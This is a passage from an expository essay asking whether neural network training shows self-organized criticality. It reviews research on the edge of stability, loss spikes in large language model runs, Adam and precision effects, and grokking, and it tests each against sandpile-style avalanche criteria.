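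An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Critical dynamics governs deep learning* (Vock and Meisel, 2025), seems at first to suggest the opposite. It covers 80 published models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. All were supercritical, but the more accurate ones were closer to the critical state, and newer models were closer than older ones. Improved training recipes also moved most models closer without changing their design. Vock and Meisel conclude that modern designs and training inherently promote critical dynamics.

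The evidence better fits a narrower conclusion, that the tuning came from selection. Over a decade, many research groups kept the designs and recipes that worked, and these tended to have more balanced signals. The 2025 paper agrees with the later one about single training runs on digits. Networks trained with the ordinary loss were consistently supercritical, and became critical only when Vock and Meisel added a penalty for departing from the critical state. Unlike the later paper's rule, the penalty raised accuracy, perhaps because gradient descent could balance it directly against the task.

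Recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and carry a memory forward, behave differently. In *Towards Critical Branching Mechanism in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ren and Feng (2026) trained LSTMs, a common type, to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. The networks had between 8 and 128 memory units, with 28 random starts for each size. Ren and Feng estimated the branching ratio from how quickly a network's activity lost its correlation with earlier activity. In the smallest networks, the ratio rose during training and came close to 0.9 around the point of best performance. Larger networks had lower ratios and stayed subcritical.

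Even a branching ratio of 0.9 is some way from critical. In the simplest branching model, a ratio of m gives an average of 1/(1 − m) events per avalanche, which is 10 at 0.9, 100 at 0.99, and grows without limit as m approaches 1. Avalanche sizes in the smallest networks did follow a power law with a cutoff, but the exponent varied substantially with the activity threshold for counting an event. Ren and Feng attribute the power law to pooling reviews with different branching ratios. In their model, each review's ratio is below 1, and the avalanches look scale-free only when such reviews are pooled.

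Training thus pushed the digit networks above the critical state and left the larger review-reading networks below it. These experiments give no sign that training generally drives networks to a critical state for signals, but none of them measured a large language model, where the result could differ.

### The edge of stability

Signals passing through layers lack one important feature of a sandpile, which is that nothing builds up from one input to the next. During training, something does. Take a model with one parameter x and loss ½ax², where a is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. The slope is ax, so a step with learning rate η gives

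x_new = x − ηax = (1 − ηa)x

The distance from the minimum shrinks only if 1 − ηa lies between −1 and 1, so the curvature must be less than 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.01, this threshold is 200. At a curvature of 190, each step multiplies x by −0.9, and x settles while jumping from one side of the minimum to the other. At 210 the factor is −1.1, and after 25 steps x is almost 11 times as far away as it started. (The loss w² has a curvature of 2. A learning rate of 1.1 puts the threshold at about 1.8, which is why that example diverged.)

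The curvature of a network's loss differs by direction, and training becomes unstable if the curvature in even one direction exceeds 2/η. Stability therefore depends on the sharpness, which is the largest curvature of the loss at the current parameters.

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured the sharpness while training networks on all their examples at every step, which removes the randomness of small batches. The sharpness kept rising while it was below 2/η, where η is the learning rate, but they did not know why. In a small network with a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness reached the threshold of 200 and the parameters began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction. The swings grew until the loss spiked about 215 steps later. The loss then continued to fall, though unevenly, and in runs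 of this kind the sharpness stayed at the threshold or just above it. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability.

The swings themselves push the sharpness back. Itin (2026), in *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability*, gives a short version of the argument. Suppose the parameters alternate between two points, each a distance δ from the centre along the steepest direction. The average loss at the two points is about

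L + ½δ²S

where L is the loss at the centre and S is the sharpness there. Because gradient descent lowers this average, it reduces S as well as L, and the pressure on S grows with the square of the swing. Once the sharpness drops below the threshold, the swings die down and it can start to rise again. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) credits this explanation to Damian and colleagues, who called it self-stabilization. *Edge Flow* (2026) builds the feedback into a continuous-time model that reproduces both the loss spikes and the oscillating sharpness.

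This is much better evidence of self-organization than the signal experiments provide, because theory fixes the critical point in advance. Cohen and colleagues trained a network until its sharpness settled at a threshold of 200, then raised the threshold to 300 by cutting the learning rate. The sharpness immediately began to rise and stopped only at the new threshold. When the sharpness is above the threshold, a large learning rate can throw the network into a flatter region, which is known as a catapult. An engineer sets the threshold by choosing the learning rate, but training then brings the network to it without further intervention.

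Itin writes that the edge of stability "has the structure of self-organized criticality", with rising sharpness as the slow drive and catapults and self-stabilization as the fast relaxation. The one-paragraph comparison includes no measurements of burst sizes. Itin also cites Katsnelson and colleagues for the claim that learning is attracted to "such a critical state", but their experiments tracked weight changes, not sharpness.

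Training at the edge of stability differs from a sandpile mainly because an avalanche may have nothing to spread through. In the basic account, only the direction of highest curvature crosses the stability threshold, and oscillations along it reduce that curvature instead of pushing other directions over the threshold. This is like a sandpile with a single site, which can return to its threshold repeatedly but can't produce a cascade. Cascades would be possible if many directions were near the threshold together and destabilized one another, but the basic account doesn't describe that case.

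The evidence is also clearest for full-batch training, which hardly anyone uses. Cohen and colleagues report that with small batches, the sharpness doesn't settle at any fixed value. Itin cites later work in which the sharpness measured on the batches is at the threshold, while the sharpness of the full loss is lower. For Adam, a widely used optimizer, the threshold applies to a rescaled version of the sharpness and is 38/η at a common setting. Cohen and colleagues also found that sharpness rises less in wider networks, so results from small networks may overstate the effect in the largest models.

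### Whether the bursts have a typical size

Knowing that a system organizes itself to a threshold is not enough to predict how large the resulting bursts will be. There are theoretical reasons to expect bursts of a typical size under some conditions and a heavy-tailed distribution of sizes under others.

Training on all the examples at once has no randomness after the start, and theory suggests it produces fairly regular bursts. Itin studied what happens when the sharpness rises slowly through the threshold. Below the threshold, every step shrinks the swings, so they are tiny when the sharpness reaches it, and the sharpness overshoots while they grow back. With a common momentum setting and no noise, sharpness that rises slowly from half the threshold should overshoot it by about 8%, and from a tenth of the threshold by about 12%. Noise shortens the delay because it keeps the swings from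 becoming so small.

In a network where Itin controlled the rise in sharpness, the measured swings matched the theory without any fitted parameters. In ordinary full-batch training, the overshoot grew with the speed of the rise, as the theory predicted, but was larger than predicted. Bursts whose timing depends on how fast and how long the sharpness has been rising resemble the regular slides of real sand more than the avalanches in a sandpile model.

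Training on small batches can cause large spikes in the loss. *Large Spikes in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Gess and Heydecker, 2026) proves this for a very simple network that trains on one example at a time. Each example multiplies the network's error by a factor that depends on the example, the learning rate and the curvature. If the average logarithm of these factors is positive, a large spike is almost certain. If it is negative but some factors exceed 1, the error usually shrinks, but a run of examples with factors above 1 can still make it very large. In that case, the chance that the loss reaches a given height falls as a power law of that height.

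The tail can be very heavy, as in a made-up case where half the examples multiply the error by 1.5 and the other half multiply it by 0.5. The error tends to shrink, because one example of each kind multiplies it by 0.75 in total. Yet its expected value stays the same at every step, since 1.5 and 0.5 average to 1. The chance that the error ever grows M-fold is therefore roughly 1/M. The loss is the square of the error, so the chance that it ever rises a hundredfold is slightly less than 1 in 10, and the chance that it ever rises ten-thousandfold is slightly less than 1 in 100.

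This corresponds to a tail exponent of 1.5 in the power-law formula, the standard value for critical avalanches. Random multiplication produces the power law, but the exponent matches that value only because of the factors chosen here. Other examples or curvatures would give other exponents.

The power law in Gess and Heydecker's theorem extends up to a loss of roughly the network's width divided by the learning rate, apart from a logarithmic correction, so wider networks can have larger spikes. Near that limit, a spike starts to reduce the curvature, much as an avalanche relaxes a sandpile. But nothing in the model raises the curvature again, as new grains rebuild a sandpile's slope, so the model cannot hold itself at a critical state. The data would still show a heavy tail with a cutoff that grows with the network's width.

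Gess and Heydecker contrast these repeated spikes with full-batch training, where a catapult typically appears as a single pronounced spike. Burst sizes at the edge of stability could thus cluster around a typical value in full-batch training and have a heavy-tailed distribution with small batches, but this is a conjecture. Searches of papers since mid-2024 found no measured distribution of burst sizes. Measuring one would not be difficult. The experiment would need thousands of bursts from networks of several widths, each trained at a fixed learning rate, with the sharpness recorded throughout to show whether the curvature recovers between bursts.

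## Loss spikes

Large training runs already produce bursts of one kind, and some developers publish the records. When Google trained PaLM, a language model it announced in 2022, the loss spiked roughly 20 times. A count like that depends on what the engineers regard as a spike, so it is hard to compare with other runs. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence replaced judgement with a rule in *K2-V2* (2025), its report on a language model with 70 billion parameters. At every step it computes

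z = (loss − m) / (1.4826 × MAD)

where m is the median loss over the most recent 1% of the run and MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of those losses from the running median. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when fluctuations follow a normal distribution. A step with z above 5 counts as a spike. Normal fluctuations would produce such a step about once in 3.5 million, and the whole run lasted 1.25 million steps.

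### Counts and timing

The team's next report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), applies the rule to six models, the largest with 375 billion parameters. A spike starts when z passes 5 and ends once z has stayed below 2 for three steps in a row. The system saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model, every 250 steps. After a bad spike, training often resumed from a checkpoint, discarding the steps taken since then, so the report separates spikes on the path to the final model from spikes on discarded branches. A rollback is a return to a checkpoint earlier than the latest one.

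| Model (parameters) | Steps | Spikes on the final path | Spikes on discarded branches | Share of spikes in the first 40% of the run | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 0.6 million | 65 | 2 | 91% | 3 |
| 3.7 billion | 1.1 million | 225 | 1 | 46% | 1 |
| 7 billion | 1.1 million | 403 | 106 | 43% | 43 |
| 32 billion | 1.1 million | 100 | 5 | 52% | 13 |
| 36 billion | 1.1 million | 30 | 3 | 67% | 5 |
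| 375 billion, phase 1 | 0.21 million | 83 | 184 | 49% | 29 |
| 375 billion, phase 2 | 0.24 million | 71 | 38 | 62% | 11 |

If spikes occurred at a steady rate, 40% of them would fall in the first 40% of a run. The 3.7- and 7-billion models come close to that, but in K2-V2 the vast majority fell in the first 40%. The K2 Team suspects the learning rate, which fell gradually in K2-V2 and in the 0.9-billion model but stayed at its peak in the other runs. This explanation is plausible because a lower learning rate raises the stability threshold. However, the 0.9-billion model is also the smallest and has a smaller vocabulary, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rate.

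### The batch and the state of the network

A loss spike depends on the state of the network as well as on the latest batch, much as an avalanche in a sandpile depends on more than the latest grain. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) note in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* that PaLM's developers replayed the batches around a spike from a different checkpoint and got no spike. In their own small models, skipping the batch that triggered a spike only postponed the next one. In *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models*, Tian and Paquette (2026) trained two networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The networks spiked at different steps, even though the order of the data, which mostly determines the ordinary fluctuations in the loss, was the same for both.

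In the largest K2-Horizon model, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555 of phase 1. Training resumed from step 199,500 ten times, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked within a few steps of it. Training got past this point after a rollback to step 196,000. More spikes followed a few hundred steps later, and training resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 got it past them.

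By step 199,500, the network was therefore already very likely to spike. A sandpile also builds up to a sudden event, but so do many systems without avalanches. The proposed causes of loss spikes differ in what builds up and in whether one part of the network has to set off another.

### Adam and its memory of past gradients

Most language models train with Adam or a close variant, which gives each parameter its own step size. Adam keeps a running average, v, of the parameter's squared gradient g², where the gradient is the slope of the loss in that parameter's direction:

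v_new = β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

Adam divides each parameter's step by √v, where v is a running average of that parameter's squared gradients, so steps become larger relative to the gradient when recent gradients have been small. At the common default of β₂ = 0.999, v changes slowly. If the gradient becomes negligible, v shrinks by 0.1% per step and halves in about 693 steps. After about 1,386 steps, v has fallen to a quarter of its original value, and the same gradient produces a step twice as large.

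Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, trace spikes to this decay and divide the process into five stages:

1. The loss falls steadily.
2. Gradients in some layers shrink as the network learns, so v decays and the effective steps grow.
3. The effective steps pass the stability threshold, and each one overshoots further than the last. The gradients now grow, but past values still dominate v, which keeps falling. The overshooting gets worse and the loss shoots up.
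4. The gradients become large enough to raise v, which shortens the steps.
5. Training is stable again and the loss falls, until the cycle repeats.

They demonstrated the cycle on the one-parameter loss ½θ². With β₂ = 0.99, training became unstable at step 782, and v kept falling until step 845. With less momentum and a much shorter memory (β₂ = 0.5), v followed the gradient closely, and the loss merely oscillated near the threshold.

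In an earlier explanation, *Loss Spike in Training Neural Networks* (Li, Xu and Zhang, 2024) proposed that the loss surface is often sharper where the loss is lower, so successful training carries a network into regions where its steps are too large. In the paper's two-parameter illustration, the slope pushes the network toward sharper ground when the loss is below 9 and toward flatter ground when it is above 9. This may well happen in real networks, but it can't explain the spikes in the ½θ² example, where the curvature is the same everywhere. Bai and colleagues think both processes probably contribute in large models.

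Their evidence from larger networks is good but limited. They trained a transformer, the design behind current language models, with about 10 million parameters, and its loss spiked seven times. Before each spike, v for some of the weights decayed by a factor of 0.999003 per step, almost exactly β₂. Lowering β₂ reduced the number of spikes in a model with 187 million parameters. Many recent large models already use a β₂ of 0.95 or less. At 0.95, v halves in about 14 steps, so slow decay of v may explain fewer of their spikes.

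A single parameter can go through the whole cycle, so no avalanche is necessary. Like a sandpile, the process has a slow build-up, a threshold and a rapid release, but it has no neighbouring sites. If one such cycle caused most spikes, their sizes might cluster around a typical value, as the sizes of slides in real sand do.

### Rounding errors

Developers usually train language models with low-precision numbers because the arithmetic is faster. Chen and colleagues studied how this affects a model's last layer, which gives every token (a word or part of a word) in the vocabulary a score called a logit. The model's prediction depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 300 to all of them should not change it. The optimizer Adam tends to push the average logit steadily away from zero, which would be harmless in exact arithmetic.

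Adding the same number to every token's score can distort the probabilities in BF16, a common 16-bit format. Between 256 and 512, BF16 can represent only even numbers. Scores of 0.4 and 1.1 differ by 0.7, which makes the second token about twice as likely as the first. Adding 300 to both gives 300.4 and 301.1, which BF16 rounds to 300 and 302. The difference is now 2, which makes the second token appear more than seven times as likely.

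The team trained models with 28 million parameters for about 28 times as long as is usually considered optimal for their size. Models that stored the last layer in BF16 failed first, those that stored it in 32-bit precision but calculated in BF16 failed later, and those that used 32-bit precision throughout the layer did not fail. The rounding error grew by orders of magnitude before each failure. Training the last layer without Adam's individual step sizes stopped the drift and prevented the failures. All these runs used unusually high learning rates to provoke failures, so the effect may be weaker in ordinary training.

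Chen and colleagues call these failures "time-bomb spikes", though they are spikes only in a loose sense, because the loss rises late in training and doesn't recover. The average score drifts until the rounding errors are too large for the model to keep learning, which doesn't require an avalanche. A run can fail this way only once, so these failures can't produce a series of events of all sizes as a sandpile does. The team found that a small design change, adjustable scaling in the normalization layers, removed most of the fast, temporary spikes.

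### Noise and heavy-tailed inputs

Gradient noise is the difference between the gradient computed on one batch and the gradient computed on the full data set. If this noise had a heavy tail, an occasional enormous gradient could cause a spike by itself. In 2019 Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban argued that the tail is heavy enough to make the variance infinite. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama objected that this analysis pooled the noise of many parameters. Some parameters are much noisier than others, and pooling them can create a heavy tail even if the noise in each is normally distributed. When they followed single parameters across many batches, the noise looked close to normal. Other researchers have since reported heavier tails in language models than in image classifiers, so the heaviness of the tail may depend on the task.

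Tian and Paquette show that spikes can occur even if the noise at each step is normal. They use a random-feature model, which passes its inputs through a fixed random matrix and trains only the final weights. The inputs have 20,000 components, and component i has a typical size of i^−α. At α = 0.3 the first component accounts for less than 1% of the total variance, and at α = 0.9 for about 53%. As they raised the learning rate, the model with α = 0.3 went straight from stable training to divergence, while the model with α = 0.9 spiked at learning rates just below divergence.

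During training, gradient noise makes the weights wander randomly around their best values, and the loss sums the squared deviations in all directions. If many directions contribute about equally, their fluctuations average out and the loss is smooth, but if a few dominate, the loss surges whenever the weights wander along one of them. The heavy tail here is in how much each direction contributes, which doesn't imply that the sizes of the spikes also have a heavy tail.

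The researchers then tested this on a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters. They provoked spikes by raising β₂ from 0.95 to 0.999, saved the network at step 21,000, and simulated six of its layers separately for the next 1,500 steps. The simulated loss had clear bumps with β₂ at 0.999 and was comparatively smooth at 0.95. The bumps moved when the random seed changed, so the simulation can identify a configuration prone to spikes but not the step when one will occur.

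Since each layer was simulated alone, the bumps did not depend on one layer disturbing another. When the real network spiked, the measured contributions of several layers jumped together, and some of the changes were far larger than the simulation could produce. Tian and Paquette suggest that correlations between layers may be part of the reason. These correlations are the most promising place to look for an avalanche, although layers would also jump together if they all responded to the same bad step. An experimenter could test which explanation is right by freezing one layer just before a spike and seeing whether the others still jump.

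### Random multiplication

The theorem of Gess and Heydecker is the only one of these accounts that gives a probability for spikes of each size. Its assumptions are strict. Besides training on one example at a time, the network has one hidden layer and a single number as input, and the correct answer is always zero. The units are linear, or of a common nonlinear type with specially chosen starting weights. Suppose example i has size s_i and comes up with probability p_i, and write η for the learning rate and λ for the curvature. When large spikes are possible but not certain, the theorem uses the positive number ϑ that solves

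Σ p_i |1 − ηλs_i²|^ϑ = 1

The chance that the loss ever climbs from L₀ to L is then roughly (L₀/L)^(ϑ/2), up to a limit set by the network's width. In the power-law formula, the tail exponent τ is 1 + ϑ/2.

For one data set of three examples, ϑ is 0.380 at a curvature of 2.60/η, 0.102 at 3.14/η and 0.315 at 3.95/η. The corresponding values of τ are 1.19, 1.05 and 1.16, so a rise in curvature can make large spikes either more or less likely. In a network with a width of a trillion, the chance of a spike large enough to change the curvature is about 1 in 190 at 2.60/η and about 1 in 4 at 3.14/η.

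The exponent τ therefore varies with the data and the learning rate. In a critical system, it should stay the same when such details change. Researchers can tell the two explanations apart by measuring τ in runs that differ only in learning rate.

A theorem about single examples may still be relevant to language models, even though they train on batches of millions of tokens. Averaging over a batch reduces noise, but Tian and Paquette found that the gradient noise in their transformer was comparable to that of a random-feature model with a batch size of about 1.

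Gess and Heydecker also sketch how the theorem might extend to a large network, which they treat as many channels that train independently. The number of spikes would then follow a Poisson distribution, which describes rare events that don't influence one another. Even in a large network, then, the spikes could occur without an avalanche.

### The recorded spikes and the five tests

The K2 Team describes the loss spikes of its largest model as "brief but heavy-tailed". In phase 1, half lasted four steps or fewer, the median spike peaked at a z of about 17, and the largest reached about 950. The team plots the distribution of peaks but doesn't fit a power law or any alternative distribution to them.

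A power law that matches those figures, starting at z = 5 with a median of 17, has a τ of about 1.57. With that τ, about four of the 83 spikes on the final path should exceed 950, but none did. An exponential with the same start and median would almost never produce a spike near that size. The true distribution seems to lie between the two, as a log-normal or a power law with a cutoff would. This is a rough check rather than a fit, because 83 spikes give only a loose estimate of the median.

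The final path also leaves out some of the largest spikes, because they made training go back to a checkpoint. In one phase-1 spike, a rise in the loss from 0.89 to 1.07 corresponded to a z of about 15. On the same scale, the jump to 18 near step 199,555, which is on a discarded branch, would have a z of roughly 1,400. Anyone who fits only the final path could mistake the engineers' interventions for a natural cutoff in spike size. Including the discarded branches can count one event many times, because they contain repeated attempts at the same stretch of training.

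The records do better on Test 1, which requires many events over a wide range. The six models had 977 spikes on their final paths, and the peaks in phase 1 of the largest model span more than two orders of magnitude. But the models differ greatly in size, so it isn't safe to pool their spikes, and no single model had more than 509, even counting discarded branches. Test 2 requires a proper fit compared with rivals, which the training logs the K2 Team has released for all six models would allow. The 7-billion-parameter model is the best place to start because it has the most spikes.

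For Test 3, the most useful comparison is between the 3.7-, 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, which have similar designs and were trained on the same 22 trillion tokens with the same recipe. Their spike counts do not rise steadily with model size, but the test concerns how large the biggest spikes are rather than how many there are. A researcher would have to measure peaks in units of loss as well as z, because z depends on how noisy each model's loss usually is.

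Test 4 compares the sizes of spikes with their durations. Half the spikes in phase 1 lasted at most four steps, which makes it hard to measure how size grows with duration, and restarts cut some of the longest ones short. The total excess loss during a spike would be a better measure of size here than its peak, but it would still describe the whole network's loss and wouldn't show whether one part of the network had set off another.

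The Adam experiments give some support to Test 5, self-correction, because v falls until training becomes unstable and then rises until training is stable again. The K2 records don't include the curvature, so they can't show whether the same thing happened there. Engineers also did much of the correcting. Of the 40 rollbacks in the largest model's run, 35 followed a spike.

So no test gives a clear pass. Tests 2 to 4 mainly need someone to analyse the logs, while Test 5 would need new measurements during training.

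### Whether spikes give warning

The K2 Team checked whether the gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient, rises before a spike. A gradient norm one standard deviation above average (on a logarithmic scale) in the last ten steps multiplied the odds that a spike would begin by 1.9 in phase 1 and 1.8 in phase 2. Readings from 11 to 100 steps earlier added no measurable information, and *K2-Horizon* cautions that the late rise may already be part of the spike. Spikes began about once in 2,500 steps on the final path of phase 1, so nearly doubling the odds still leaves the chance at any step below one in a thousand.

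Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026), in *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, report much better warnings from the loss itself. They trained small transformers to do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, and tested two measures. The first, roughness, is the typical step-to-step change in the logarithm of the loss, divided by its overall variation in the same window. A low value means the loss is moving smoothly. The second, more elaborate measure estimates how many independent quantities are needed to describe the recent movement of the loss. Karlov and Kravatskiy set the alarm thresholds on one group of runs and tested them on another. Roughness warned of all 23 spikes and the second measure of 22, each with 2.44 false alarms per 10,000 steps.

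These results don't necessarily conflict. The K2 Team looked for a rise in the gradient norm over 100 steps, while Karlov and Kravatskiy looked for a change in the pattern of the loss over 500. The models and tasks were also very different, and 23 spikes is a small sample. The false-alarm rate would matter more in a long run. Over the 1.1 million steps of the 32-billion-parameter model, that rate would produce about 270 false alarms, against 105 real spikes. Running the roughness measure on the published K2 logs would be an easy way to test whether it works at that scale.

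Curvature is more closely tied to the cause. Bai and colleagues track the curvature in the direction of the gradient. In one small network, the spike came just as this curvature crossed the stability threshold, five steps after the largest curvature in any direction had crossed it. In another network, the largest curvature exceeded the threshold ten times, but only seven spikes followed. For the 10-million-parameter transformer, they smoothed their measure by taking the lowest of three consecutive values, and it matched all seven spikes. One of the three values comes from the following step, so this version confirms a spike instead of predicting it. The calculation also requires a lot of computation in models much larger than 200 million parameters.

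All these methods are meant to predict spikes, but none predicts their size, which is what a forecaster of extreme events would most want to know.

### Spikes and capability

A loss spike is usually a temporary drop in performance, while a capability jump is a gain. Even if spikes proved to have a heavy tail, gains might not. In the K2 run, the loss rose from 0.9 to 18, but it could not have fallen from 0.9 by more than 0.9, because it can't go below zero.

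Ability can also change sharply without a loss spike. During a later stage of training, the 3.7-billion model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by about 28 percentage points, and its score on school mathematics problems fell by about 15. The loss did not spike, and both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint tested. Most spikes cause no lasting harm, although *K2-V2* reports that wide ones sometimes hurt performance on later tests.

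Some spikes may even help. Gess and Heydecker's theorem implies that large spikes move a network to flatter regions of the loss, which many researchers associate with better performance on new data. Li and colleagues found that spikes can simplify a network by making units in the same layer more alike. The most direct link between spikes and better performance comes from grokking in small networks that learn arithmetic. Karlov and Kravatskiy recount that earlier researchers saw these networks' accuracy on unseen examples improve around the time of a spike.

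## Grokking

Grokking resembles a capability jump more than a loss spike does, because the network gains an ability and keeps it. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported grokking in a paper titled *Grokking*, using small transformers of about 400,000 parameters trained to fill in missing entries in arithmetic tables. One table was for addition modulo 97, in which 90 + 20 wraps around to 13. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

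The best-known example in "Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets" is division modulo 97. Without zero, this is subtraction modulo 96 with the symbols renamed. The network trained on half the division table and had almost memorized it within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved until step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to become nearly perfect.

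The delay grows sharply as the training data shrinks. When a network learning to combine permutations trained on 25–30% of the table, each 1% cut in the data raised the median delay by 40–50%. Five such cuts would make it roughly five to eight times as long. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, greatly reduced the amount of data the network needed.

### A circuit that grows gradually

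In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer does addition modulo 113. The model trained on 30% of all input pairs, memorized them early, and generalized after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

The network adds numbers by rotation, much as a clock does. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is a turn of 270° and 5 is a turn of 150°. Together they make 420°, a full turn plus 60°, which is 2 o'clock. For inputs a and b, the network gives each possible answer c a score that depends on

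cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where k is a whole number that sets how far the clock turns per unit. The cosine is largest when c is the right answer. With a single k, however, some wrong answer always scores 99.8% as much. The network therefore adds up the scores for five values of k, which have different near misses. When the team removed those five frequencies, accuracy fell to chance, and when they removed the other 95% of frequencies, performance slightly improved.

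Once Nanda and colleagues knew the finished circuit, they could look for it earlier in training. They measured the loss with only the circuit's five frequencies kept, and again with only those five removed. Both measures changed continuously before the network grokked. They divide training into memorization, formation of the general circuit, and a cleanup in which weight decay removes the memorized answers. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumps during the cleanup, when the general circuit is already in place.

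This account explains how a jump can be sudden even though its cause is not. It is less useful for forecasting because researchers usually derive such measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier checkpoints, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. The same survey describes a related theory by Varma and colleagues, in which a circuit that memorizes competes under weight decay with a more efficient one that generalizes. They used the theory to predict, correctly, that some networks would generalize only partly and that others would fall back to memorizing.

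Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, emphasize the overall size of the weights. Training loss is low for any sufficiently large weights, but test loss is low only in a middle range. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training examples right away and generalize only after its weights have shrunk. They used this idea to induce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on arithmetic. Without such intervention, grokking may be rare outside small problems. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that attempts to observe the standard form of grokking in realistic settings had so far failed.

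### A first-order transition

*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) treats a fully trained network as a physical system in equilibrium and examines how its state changes with the noise in training, the amount of data or the network's width. Before the transition, every unit in the hidden layer fluctuates around a state that doesn't match the feature the network needs to learn. At the transition, a second state that matches the feature becomes equally favourable. Some units then occupy one state and some the other, like droplets of water forming in vapour.

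In their model of modular addition, this mixture appears when the noise variance falls to about 0.227 and lasts until the variance reaches about 0.175. Over that range, the network's error shrinks by 30%. For a second task, they trained 200 networks at each of several sizes, and the weights of the larger networks matched the theory better.

The theory explains how a feature can appear abruptly as conditions change, which is not quite the same as explaining why it appears late in a single training run. It also uses an approximation that removes the gap between training and test performance, although that gap did appear in the paper's experiments with networks trained on limited data.

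Other evidence on this account is mixed. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the network fixed and used the modulus as the size of the system. They varied the share of the table used for training and measured how concentrated the network's internal activity was in five leading directions. As the modulus grew to 397, the change from low to high concentration became sharper at a training share of roughly 40%. Differences between runs also peaked more strongly at larger moduli, which fits a real transition better than a gradual one.

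It is unresolved whether that transition is first-order. One statistic suggested that it was for the two largest moduli, but the runs did not split into the two distinct groups expected if two states coexist. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* found no entropy barrier between memorizing and generalizing, meaning that the intermediate states a network would have to pass through are not scarce. That counts against a first-order transition.

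### What each account implies about avalanches

If Nanda and colleagues are right, grokking does not require an avalanche. The circuit grows steadily, and accuracy jumps because it depends on that growth in a very nonlinear way.

A first-order transition would produce a real jump, but the difference between the two states would set its size. Rubin and colleagues' model also lacks the chain reaction of a sandpile, in which a toppling site brings its neighbours closer to toppling. The model's units affect one another only through the remaining error, and each unit that switches reduces this error, which weakens the pull on the others to switch.

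A sandpile account predicts cascades of many sizes, up to a limit that grows with network size. Such cascades can't be detected from test accuracy, which on modular addition typically rises once per run, from around 1% to nearly 100%. The size of the jump is therefore known in advance, and only its timing is uncertain. Researchers looking for cascades have to examine the training process itself, as Ping Wang did in two papers from April 2026.

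### Wang's avalanche probe

Wang's method starts from the gradient at one moment of training, which is a list of N numbers, one for each parameter. A rule adapted from an earthquake model then spreads the large values around:

1. Link the N parameters in a random graph, where each has about four neighbours on average. These links have nothing to do with the network's own connections.
2. Set a threshold at the 90th percentile of gradient size, ignoring signs.
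3. Call every parameter above the threshold active. Each active parameter keeps 70% of its value and divides the other 30% equally among its neighbours.
4. Repeat this sweep with the same threshold until no parameter is active, or until 20 sweeps are complete.

The avalanche's size is the total number of activations, so a parameter that is active in three sweeps counts three times. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and an active parameter at 1.0 has three neighbours. The parameter drops to 0.7 and each neighbour gains 0.1. A neighbour at 0.75 rises to 0.85 and becomes active in the next sweep.

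Wang repeats this for networks of different sizes, takes the largest avalanche in each epoch, s_max, and fits

s_max ∝ N^D

This is a form of finite-size scaling, with the number of parameters as the system size. Doubling the parameters doubles the largest avalanche if D is 1 and multiplies it by 2.3 if D is 1.2.

The first paper, *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, uses XOR, a task with two inputs, each 0 or 1, where the right answer is 1 only if exactly one input is 1. The second paper adds transformers that learn addition modulo 59.

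| | XOR | Modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| Network sizes | 8, from 81 to 2,001 parameters | 6, from 6,635 to 115,003 parameters |
| Possible inputs | 4 | 3,481 |
| Separate test set | None | 20% of inputs |
| D before grokking | 0.90 ± 0.02 | 1.12 ± 0.02 |
| D after grokking | 1.20 ± 0.02 | 0.92 ± 0.02 |
| D for random gradients | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 1.00 |

The random gradients are artificial, drawn independently from a bell curve. They give a D of about 1, and in both tasks D crosses that value around the time of grokking. Wang proposes as a general principle that grokking happens when D crosses 1, and interprets D = 1 as a critical state.

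In the XOR paper, the redistributed gradients also went into training, turning each update by about 30°. As a control, the second paper reports new runs of both tasks in which the probe worked only on copies. D still crossed 1, and around grokking it differed from its value in the original runs by at most 0.11 for XOR and 0.14 for modular addition. Leaving out any one network size in modular addition changed D by at most 0.08. D crossed 1 similarly with a second modulus, 47, and stayed above 1 in networks that never grokked.

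These controls are evidence of a real but modest change in the gradients around grokking. The 0.14 difference is larger than the distance of either modular addition value from 1, but smaller than the 0.20 gap between those two values. The timing is also imprecise, because the window that Wang treats as critical runs from half the grokking epoch to one and a half times it.

### What the exponent measures

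Calling this change a critical transition is much harder to justify. The avalanches come from the probe, because ordinary training doesn't pass gradient from one parameter to another along random links. Wang describes them as a way to measure how the gradients are correlated, much as a physicist disturbs a material to see how it responds.

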